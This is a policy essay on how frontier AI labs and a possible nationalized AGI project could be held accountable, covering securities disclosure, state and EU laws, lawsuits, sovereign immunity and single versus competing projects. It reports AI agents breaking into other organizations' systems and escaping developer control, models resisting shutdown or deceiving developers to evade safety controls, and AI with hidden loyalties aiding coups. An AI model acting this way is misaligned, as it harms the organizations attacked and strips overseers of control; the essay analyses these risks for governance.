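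Investors had more information but were no more cautious. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its shares opened 34 percent above the offering price when trading began on November 19. Wharton professor David Hsu, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, called the risk "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences". It can be rational for an investor to buy anyway, because shareholders can lose only what they paid, however much damage the company does.

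People who are neither shareholders nor customers would bear the rest of the damage. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident might cause losses too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If the company ran out of money, its victims could win in court and still not be paid in full. The federal government could pay them, but only if Congress allowed the claim.

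### What a stock-market listing discloses

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion. As a public company, it must now publish audited accounts, executive pay, dealings with insiders and its main business risks. It must also report major events, usually within four business days, including a change of chief executive and any cyberattack on its systems that matters to investors.

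OpenAI is still private and generally has none of these duties. Altman said in September 2026 that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). Greg Brockman said in November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). When OpenAI lists, it will have to file a document like Anthropic's.

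Anthropic's filing has 335 pages, and nearly a third of them describe risks, including models that resist being shut down and new models that arrive too quickly for the company to test properly. The public learns far less about a special access program. But most of the warnings describe what could happen rather than what has happened. The law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so a frightening test result might stay secret if it didn't threaten the company's value. Securities rules also forbid companies from including classified information in their filings.

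A company that gives investors only a vague warning about a problem can still be sued if the problem has already happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed the private data of Google+ users. Alphabet didn't mention the flaw in its next reports to investors and instead referred them to earlier, general warnings about privacy. An appeals court let a shareholder lawsuit proceed, and in 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle it. A publicly traded lab would take a similar risk if it warned that its models might escape their controls when one already had. Any money would go to its shareholders, but the lawsuit could make the incident public.

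### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It removed that promise on February 24, 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. Under the new policy, it would consider delaying development over a catastrophic risk only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It had hoped that other labs and governments would adopt similar rules, but governments had moved slowly. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to restrict itself alone while competitors moved ahead quickly.

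The argument may be correct, since a pause by one lab could leave the world no safer, and Anthropic was open about the change. But a promise to pause would be hard to keep mainly when rivals were close behind, and the new policy no longer requires a pause in that situation. Lack of money wasn't an obvious obstacle to pausing. On September 30 Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the $69.8 billion it had to pay over the next year for computing and other commitments, though it would also have lost customers and staff by pausing.

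Nobody outside Anthropic could have stopped the change to the policy. The board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto and hadn't yet appointed a majority of the directors. A law requiring a pause would have been harder to remove, since Congress would have had to repeal it in public. An internal rule at a nationalized lab would offer less protection than a law, because the president could cancel it.

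On the day of the listing, Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the company's filing as saying that it wouldn't slow down on its own. If Amodei's promise turns out to be false, shareholders who relied on it could try to sue for their losses, although courts often dismiss such broad statements as too vague to mislead anyone. The rest of the public would have no claim for breach of the promise, because they have no contract with Anthropic.

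## Outside regulators and governments that regulate themselves

A law can turn a lab's safety promise into a duty that officials enforce. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws for frontier AI. In early December 2026, only the Californian and European laws were in force, and nobody appears to have paid a fine for breaking the frontier-model rules in either.

### The duties on private labs

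California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and it puts heavier duties on developers that earned more than $500 million the year before. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model before deploying it. Every three months, they must send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

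The company writes its own framework, so the state mostly checks whether the company has been honest. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, described the law to Fortune (2026) as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and tell the truth about it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services received broad power to write and enforce rules. That power may matter more than the fines, because the department can tighten a rule without a new statute.

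Illinois went further than the other two states in July 2026. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The company chooses and pays the auditor, as it does under the White House Accord, but the Illinois attorney general can seek a penalty if the company skips the audit. The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

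| Law | Heaviest duties fall on | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
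| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 calculations | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A $1 million fine is less than 0.001 percent of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September 2026. A 3 percent fine on a company with $50 billion in turnover would be $1.5 billion. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them. None of these three laws gives an American state a comparable power.

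### What regulators had done by December 2026

In October the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety measures, outside testing and monitoring, after their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. On November 6 it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that her officials had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A formal investigation could follow.

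It's unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree because the agents were running on models still in testing. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they do once a model gets out and affects the European market, which the official says happened with Hugging Face. If the courts agree, the Act will apply to an unreleased model only after its developer has lost control of it.

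SB 53 has a similar gap. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face attack. A lab may also have to report a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but the deception would be harder to prove than the break-in.

In February 2026, the Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53, saying that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, but no public case over the release appears to have followed.

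When California sued OpenAI on November 16, the complaint's caption named two much older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing dangerous models in an environment it should have known was insecure. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages.

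OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted only 80 incidents, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. But California courts can count violations broadly. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The penalty was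 that large because the company had sent out so many misleading messages.

Four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX four days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits are seeking a court order, not damages. SB 53 doesn't let private groups sue over noncompliance, and the unfair competition law lets them sue only if they have lost money or property, a requirement that doesn't apply to Bonta. The court may therefore dismiss the nonprofits' case.

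### The Federal Trade Commission

The federal inquiry is at an earlier stage. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing, and plans to seek testimony from top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

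The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offense under that general power. Instead, it normally obtains an order telling the company what to do, and can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. An order against OpenAI could therefore matter later even if the company paid nothing now.

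The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the Super Intelligence Force. Since *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss him at will, which he can't do to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, or the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. Trump opposes binding regulation of AI, so the labs have less to fear from the FTC than its powers suggest.

President Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that some of those laws conflict with federal rules. Neither is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. But the pressure may have had some effect. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled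 on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

Congress could override the states more securely. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19 one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed letting stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

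### Injury suits

People injured by a lab can sue under state law for negligence or a defective product without waiting for a regulator, and a jury can award damages far above the fines in the AI statutes. They have to prove that the lab's carelessness or the defect caused their injury, which is easier when one person used one chatbot for months than when an unknown attacker used a model to help write malware.

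Most of the early injury suits are therefore about chatbots. In 2025 a family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their teenage son to suicide. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that at least eight states have since sued over harm to children and other users. It also reports that British Columbia has sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

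These suits have had some effect outside court. Bonta said in September 2025 that he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response to concerns about children, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). But a lab can learn little from the suits about what it would owe after an accident with an unreleased model.

### Why state laws stop at a federal project

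In 1920 the Supreme Court ruled that Maryland couldn't punish a Post Office driver for driving a mail truck without a state license. States can't regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress clearly consents, because otherwise one state could obstruct work that Congress had ordered for the whole country.

The Court applies this rule strictly. Kentucky tried to make army bases, Tennessee Valley Authority power plants and an Atomic Energy Commission plant get state air pollution permits. Federal law already made federal facilities comply with state pollution requirements, but in *Hancock v. Train* (1976) the Court held that the law wasn't clear enough to make them get permits. Congress changed the law the next year.

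Ohio had the same experience with fines when it sued the Energy Department over hazardous waste at the Fernald uranium plant near Cincinnati. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Congress hadn't consented to state penalties for past violations. About six months later, Congress consented to such penalties for hazardous waste. It could do the same for AI, but it would have to decide that state officials should have power over a project it might regard as vital to national security.

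A nationalized AGI project could therefore ignore most of SB 53 if federal employees ran it. Parts of the law wouldn't apply anyway. The definition of catastrophic risk in *California SB 53* (2025) excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and a project that sold nothing would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, however much it spent.

Bonta would also lose the use of subpoenas, since a state court generally can't force federal officials to testify or hand over records. If the Hugging Face attack had come from a federal project, he could have asked its director for information but not compelled an answer.

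European regulators would have little more success. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It might cover a public chatbot that a federal corporation sold in Europe, and the Commission could restrict access to that product, but it couldn't inspect the classified work behind it.

### When one agency regulates another

Federal agencies regulate one another, but usually with weaker penalties than private employers face. Workplace safety inspectors can fine a private employer for a dangerous machine. If they find the same machine at a federal agency, they can order the agency to fix it but can't impose a fine. The Postal Service has been the main exception since 1998.

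The Justice Department has long held that one executive agency generally can't sue another, because both answer to the president, who can settle the dispute. Congress has allowed agencies to fine each other in some cases, such as for hazardous waste violations. A fine may leave an agency with less to spend and embarrass its managers, but an agency has no shareholders who could lose money.

In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency accused the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, of rebuilding old coal plants without installing the pollution controls that the Clean Air Act required. The TVA fought the EPA's order to comply, and in 2003 an appeals court found the procedure behind the order unconstitutional. The two agencies and several states didn't settle until 2011, when the TVA agreed to pay $10 million and spend an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion on cleaner plants.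 So a federal regulator can win against a federal business, but this case took 12 years, and the TVA was unusually easy to sue.

A president who wanted his AGI project to be safe could quickly make its regulator powerful. If he was in a hurry, he could tell the regulator not to interfere, and after *Slaughter* he could replace its leaders if they refused.

### Evidence from plants that already have both kinds of owner

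Local governments and private companies run many of the same kinds of facility under the same environmental laws. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities to test whether ownership affects compliance, controlling statistically for other differences between them. It covers roughly 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and about 4,200 water systems under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

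| | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals | 9 percent more likely to be out of compliance, and 20 percent more likely to commit a high-priority violation |
| Water systems | 14 percent more health violations, and 29 percent more likely to break monitoring rules |
| Fines for power plants and hospitals that broke the law | 20 percent less likely |
| Formal enforcement against water systems that broke the law | 3 percent less likely |

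Konisky and Teodoro suggest that compliance can be politically harder for a public agency than for a private firm, because the agency has to raise taxes or prices that voters notice. An agency can also complain about a rule to friendly politicians. The regulator knows that taxpayers or customers will pay any fine and that it can't shut down a town's only water supply.

This is good evidence that governments can be difficult to regulate, but some of the differences are small. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the law were only 1 percent less likely than private ones to receive any punitive sanction. Ownership wasn't randomly assigned, so some unmeasured difference, such as older equipment, could explain part of the gap. The figures also come from regulators' records, which miss undetected violations.

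The monitoring result seems the most relevant to AI. Water systems break monitoring rules when they fail to test the water or report the results, and most of the new AI laws require companies to test and report too. The political reasons for weak enforcement would probably be stronger for a single AGI project the president considered vital than for a town's waterworks. But the local agencies in the study mostly answered to state or federal regulators, while a federal AGI project would answer to a regulator inside its own government. The study contains no case like that, so its percentages shouldn't be used as forecasts.

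Catherine Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found evidence that the profit motive doesn't necessarily make a dangerous technology less safe. Around 2000, utilities with state-regulated prices sold nearly half of America's 103 nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some politicians feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at the others over the same years, using measures such as fires, workers' radiation exposure and unplanned events that could start an accident. Safety didn't get worse after the sales, and it improved on some measures.

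Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that the reactors' operating performance rose by about 10 percent after deregulation and consolidation, mainly because they had fewer and shorter outages. The study is about what happens when an owner has more to gain from running a plant well. A reactor that shuts down after a safety problem earns nothing, and under market prices its owner bears that loss. The study isn't mainly a comparison of public and private ownership, because most of the sellers were already private companies with shareholders. New York's state power authority, which sold two reactors in 2000, was an exception.

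AI labs have different incentives from nuclear plant owners. OpenAI's revenue kept growing after its agents attacked Hugging Face, because it could keep selling ChatGPT while it investigated. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stationed inspectors at every nuclear plant and could keep a reactor closed. Hausman's result would apply better to AI if a regulator had the same powers over labs. The EU's power to restrict access to a model comes closest, but the European Commission hasn't used it.

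### The Atomic Energy Commission

The federal government has already used one agency to both develop and regulate a dangerous technology. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the Manhattan Project's work in 1947 and built and tested nuclear weapons. In 1954 Congress also told it to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to protect the public from that industry's accidents.

The conflict appeared almost immediately. In 1956 a group of companies asked to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's own committee of safety experts wrote that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The AEC withheld the report and issued the construction permit. Commissioner Thomas Murray told Congress about the report, and in 1957 Congress required the committee's reports on reactor applications to be public.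 The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, though almost no radiation escaped.

The AEC was a harder agency to question about its own weapons tests. Between 1951 and 1962 it set off about 100 nuclear explosions above ground in Nevada, and it was also the main source of information about whether the fallout was dangerous. In 1957 it gave people living near the site a booklet advising them not to worry about fallout.

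More than 4,000 sheep died in the region after the tests of spring 1953. Ranchers sued, government experts denied that radiation was responsible, and the ranchers lost in 1956. In 1982 the judge who had ruled against them, Sherman Christensen, concluded that the government had deceived his court by concealing evidence and pressuring witnesses. An appeals court disagreed that this amounted to fraud and reversed him. Even if the appeals court was right, the ranchers had to get much of the science they needed for their lawsuit from the agency that had run the tests.

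By the early 1970s, critics in Congress and elsewhere no longer trusted the AEC to judge reactors it was also promoting. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the agency. In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulating civilian reactors, and a separate research agency, later part of the Energy Department, took over development.

The 1974 split of the Atomic Energy Commission is often cited as a model for AI, but the new regulator it created had no general authority over nuclear weapons plants. The agency that made the weapons went on supervising its own safety. In 1988 Congress added an outside board for those plants, but the board can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary may reject. The FBI raided one of the plants, Rocky Flats, the next year. A classified AGI project would have more in common with the weapons plants than with a civilian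 power station, so it would probably be left to regulate itself too.

A separate AI regulator would also be harder to staff than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was in 1975. The government could then transfer regulators the Atomic Energy Commission had already trained, but it would have to recruit AGI regulators from the same small group of researchers the project wanted to hire.

A separate regulator would not necessarily be independent of the president either. Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025, and Hanson said he was given no cause.

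### Allen v. United States

People who thought the AEC's fallout had given them cancer could sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which partly waives the government's immunity for its employees' negligence. But under the act, the government remains immune from claims about discretionary functions, even if the official abused that discretion.

Courts now apply this exception in two steps:

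1. They ask whether the employee had a choice. If a statute, regulation or policy told her exactly what to do and she didn't do it, the exception doesn't apply.
2. If she had a choice, they ask whether it was the kind that involves public policy, such as weighing safety against cost or military need. If so, the government is immune.

Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from a vaccine as a baby in 1979. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue because officials had no discretion to ignore a specific rule.

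Whether people harmed by an AGI project could sue would depend largely on how Congress wrote the law. If the law required the project to disconnect any model that failed a particular test, and the staff left one connected, the victims could probably sue. If it told the director to manage risks responsibly, his choice of safeguards would probably be immune from suit, even if it was careless. A legislature that knows little about a new technology tends to write the vaguer kind of law.

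In *Allen v. United States*, nearly 1,200 people sued over cancers and deaths they blamed on the Nevada bomb tests. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims as examples. He accepted that the decision to test bombs was a protected policy choice, but he thought the government had to use ordinary care in carrying it out, which included measuring the fallout and warning people about it. In 1984 he found the government liable on ten of the 24 claims.

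The government won on appeal in April 1987. The Tenth Circuit held that the AEC had also made a policy choice when it decided how much to monitor and what to tell the public. No rule had required a specific warning, so it didn't matter whether the AEC had been negligent. The judges expressed sympathy for the victims but said their compensation was a matter for Congress. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988.

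Jenkins's approach seems fairer to the victims, since telling families to stay indoors would hardly have prevented the government from testing a bomb. But the appeals court reasoned that more warnings might have increased public opposition to the tests, and that the AEC had weighed this risk. This is the most troubling part of the ruling for accountability, because the court protected a decision about how much the public should know on the ground that the agency had considered the political consequences of telling them.

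A private company that had exposed the same families would have had no such immunity of its own, although a contractor might have shared some of the government's. The families would have found it just as hard to prove that fallout caused a particular cancer.

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990, 39 years after the first Nevada test. In the act, Congress apologized and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties downwind and later developed one of the listed diseases. They didn't have to prove that fallout caused the disease or that anyone was negligent, so many people who would have lost in court received money. By June 2024, when it stopped taking new claims, the program had paid more than $2.6 billion on more than 40,000 claims, including those of uranium miners and test workers.

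In July 2025 Congress revived the program, extended it to New Mexico and raised the payment for people downwind to $100,000. The Manhattan Project had tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico 80 years earlier, and most of the adults who lived near that test had died by the time Congress acted.

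## One project or several competing ones

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and the commission could not stop it. The agency had made thousands of nuclear weapons, but they gave it no leverage over Congress, which controlled its funding. An overseer can impose consequences only while it has power that the body it oversees lacks. Overseers might lose that power over an AGI project if its AI were far better than anyone else's at research, planning, persuasion and hacking. Judges could still rule against the project and Congress could still vote to close it, but perhaps nobody could enforce those decisions.

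This danger depends partly on how many projects there are, regardless of who owns them. If three developers have similar systems, officials can use one developer's AI to check another's claims, and they can shut down one project without losing the technology. With a single project, officials would have to rely on the system they were supposed to supervise.

### Forethought's case against a single project

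*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough note from the research nonprofit Forethought, examines the effects of merging all Western AGI development into one project. It tentatively concludes that the merger would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

Merging the labs into a single project would remove the outsiders best able to expose wrongdoing. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the weaknesses they found. A single project would have no rival with the skill and motive to test its models this way.

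Competition also spreads the technology, because a company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to companies that sell theirs. A monopolist can hold back its best system and leave everyone else weaker. The last part of the argument is that a president has limited time, so several projects would each keep some independence from the government, whereas a single project would probably work very closely with it.

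Congress could try to recreate these checks by law. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and resell a single project's models, or barring the project from lobbying or from investing in media companies. But a project that shares its models only because a rule requires it can stop sharing them when the rule changes. Forethought says it has seen no plan that comes close to explaining what would make a central project respect its checks "once it has huge amounts of power".

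The possible benefits of merging are harder to assess. A single project would end the race between Western labs, which could leave more time for testing, but teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies too. Pooling the West's chips might give the United States a longer lead over China and more time to pause. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a government that had justified the project as a race would find it politically hard to stop.

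A merger would give spies fewer targets but make the remaining one more valuable. Forethought thinks the government could protect several projects well enough. That may be optimistic, since anyone trying to steal a frontier model would only need to breach the company with the weakest security.

Forethought says it could easily be wrong about any of this. It also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, below 10 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might accept more concentrated power to reduce racing.

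But people who fear AI more don't always support a national project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers human extinction a likely result of the current course. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both a US national project and lightly regulated private development. They think a national project would be better at keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists, but they rate its risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime as high, and those of private development as medium. They reject both options and want countries to work together to build the means to halt AI development. Their ratings are judgments, and the two options differ in both who owns the projects and how many there are, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more.

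Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. The choice is still hard to avoid, because a good version of either needs a competent government, whether to design a single project or to regulate competing ones.

### When leaders no longer need their staff

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power doesn't by itself lead to catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it would fail. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) try to do this in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that leaders who wanted to seize power have always needed many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this need.

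On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders halfheartedly, and enough legislators got inside to vote the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited both the citizens who had resisted and the reluctant soldiers and police.

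Refusal can also work more slowly. In October 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richard Nixon found a third official to do it, but the public reaction forced him to accept a new prosecutor.

Davidson and his coauthors worry about three risks. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only them. The people who build AI could give it a hidden loyalty that survives testing. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to gain power until nobody could resist them. A president, a general or a company's chief executive might do any of these.

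Replacing staff with AI would also weaken an important check inside an AGI project. OpenAI's employees could bring Altman back in 2023 because the company needed them. If AI did most of the research, a mass resignation would harm the project much less. But staff don't always use this power to hold leaders accountable, and OpenAI's employees used it against the board that had fired Altman.

The argument assumes AI that is very capable and reliably obedient. The agents that attacked Hugging Face give little reason to expect such obedience, so a leader who planned a coup with similar systems would be taking a considerable risk. Developers could also train AI to refuse unlawful orders, which would partly replace human refusals, but the person giving the orders might also control the training.

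Davidson and his coauthors want AI developers to write and enforce rules against misuse that apply to their own leaders, audit their systems for hidden loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for official use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A single project could adopt most of these measures, but it couldn't provide a second independent supplier, and its auditors would have no equally capable outside system to help them look for hidden loyalties.

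### Why rivals may be a poor check

Competition can make every competitor less careful. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because its rivals wouldn't pause with it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* predicts that competitive pressure will undermine the companies' safety promises generally, and counts this in favor of a government project. Such a project could set one threshold for stopping without the risk that a less careful American lab would overtake it, though China still might.

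Competing labs also tend to have the same faults. They build similar systems by similar methods. GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tested. A lab that knows its own models have a problem may not want to draw attention to the same problem in a competitor's.

Several companies can also strengthen one government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes frontier AI as an oligopoly of five companies and argues that corporate and state concentration lead to similar outcomes for individuals. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, imagines the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government that uses it for surveillance. Having three sellers instead of one would not help the people under surveillance.

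*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that probably no human can be trusted with control of an AGI able to dominate humanity. If several people had one, any of them could try to subjugate everyone else. Rivals would be a safeguard only if they could detect and defeat the attempt, which depends on how far ahead the leader is and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. A second lab a year behind the leader might be unable to stop it.

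The number of companies can also fall. OpenAI's directors reportedly approached Amodei about merging their company with Anthropic while Altman was briefly gone in 2023, and he declined. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two companies could split the revenue and each cover its training costs, and antitrust law would discourage a merger. But a lab whose AI sped up its own research might pull so far ahead that its competitors no longer mattered.

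A dominant company might then try to seize power itself. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a private company less likely to succeed than a government-led project, because the government it operates under starts with far more force and can monitor the company and take it over. The history of the East India Company gives this some support. In the early 1800s its army was about twice the size of Britain's, but Parliament could still end its rule in 1858. By then, however, the company had governed much of India for about a century.

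A government's advantage in force would also be less useful if its army and police depended on the company's AI. Officials might not discover that the systems were secretly loyal to the company until they ordered the systems to act against it.

### Whether safety features would make a single project answerable

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* sets three priorities for a government project: to keep measuring how hard it is to control AI that is smarter than people, to keep the option of abandoning the race, and to plan from the start for what happens after AGI exists.

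Under the first of the proposed safeguards, technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing, and whenever a model showed a capability listed as dangerous. For urgent warnings, the paper recommends copying a government system for critical intelligence, which in its first year cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

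Any technician who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order an immediate halt. Staff could take less urgent objections to a panel outside their chain of command, and a representative could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous.

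Before starting a large training run, using a new model internally or giving it more access, the staff would have to convince a supermajority of the project's expert board that the step was safe. According to the paper, this may be impossible for very advanced models, so the project would probably need pauses.

These measures would probably make the project safer, but they would do less to make it answerable to anyone outside the executive branch. The regular reports go to the project's leaders, designated executive officials, the board, the auditors and the risk monitors. The project could follow every reporting rule and pause whenever it should without most of Congress learning that anything had gone wrong.

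The board comes closest to a forum in Bovens's sense, because it could demand information, question the staff and refuse permission. But the paper would limit the board, as far as possible, to technical safety. It could stop a model that might escape, but would have little say over a perfectly controllable one that the president wanted to use against his opponents. The paper recommends appointing members much as presidents appoint nuclear safety officials, with Senate confirmation, but after *Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss them at will.

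The paper also suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise, who could report to Congress, though a president can remove inspectors general too. Its plan for stopping a coup by project insiders includes emergency shutdowns and military intervention, which could work against a rogue director but not against a commander in chief who was part of the plot. The paper places the concentration of power outside its scope, so it would be unfair to fault it for leaving this problem unsolved, but anyone who cites these features as an answer to Forethought would still have to solve it.

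### Separating ownership from number

| | Who could stop a dangerous decision | How that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| One public project | The president at once, or Congress and the courts | The president made the decision, and nobody else has comparable AI |
| Several public projects | The same people, with advice from rival experts | All the projects answer to the same president |
| One dominant firm | Its board, or a government that can regulate it or take it over | The government has come to depend on the firm's AI |
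| Several firms | Their boards and the government, with rivals able to replace the firm | The firms race, merge or all accept the same unlawful request |

A government could run several competing AGI projects. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and the two laboratories still review each other's work. This helps the government find technical mistakes, but it doesn't protect voters from a president who misuses a working weapon, because both laboratories are part of the same executive branch.

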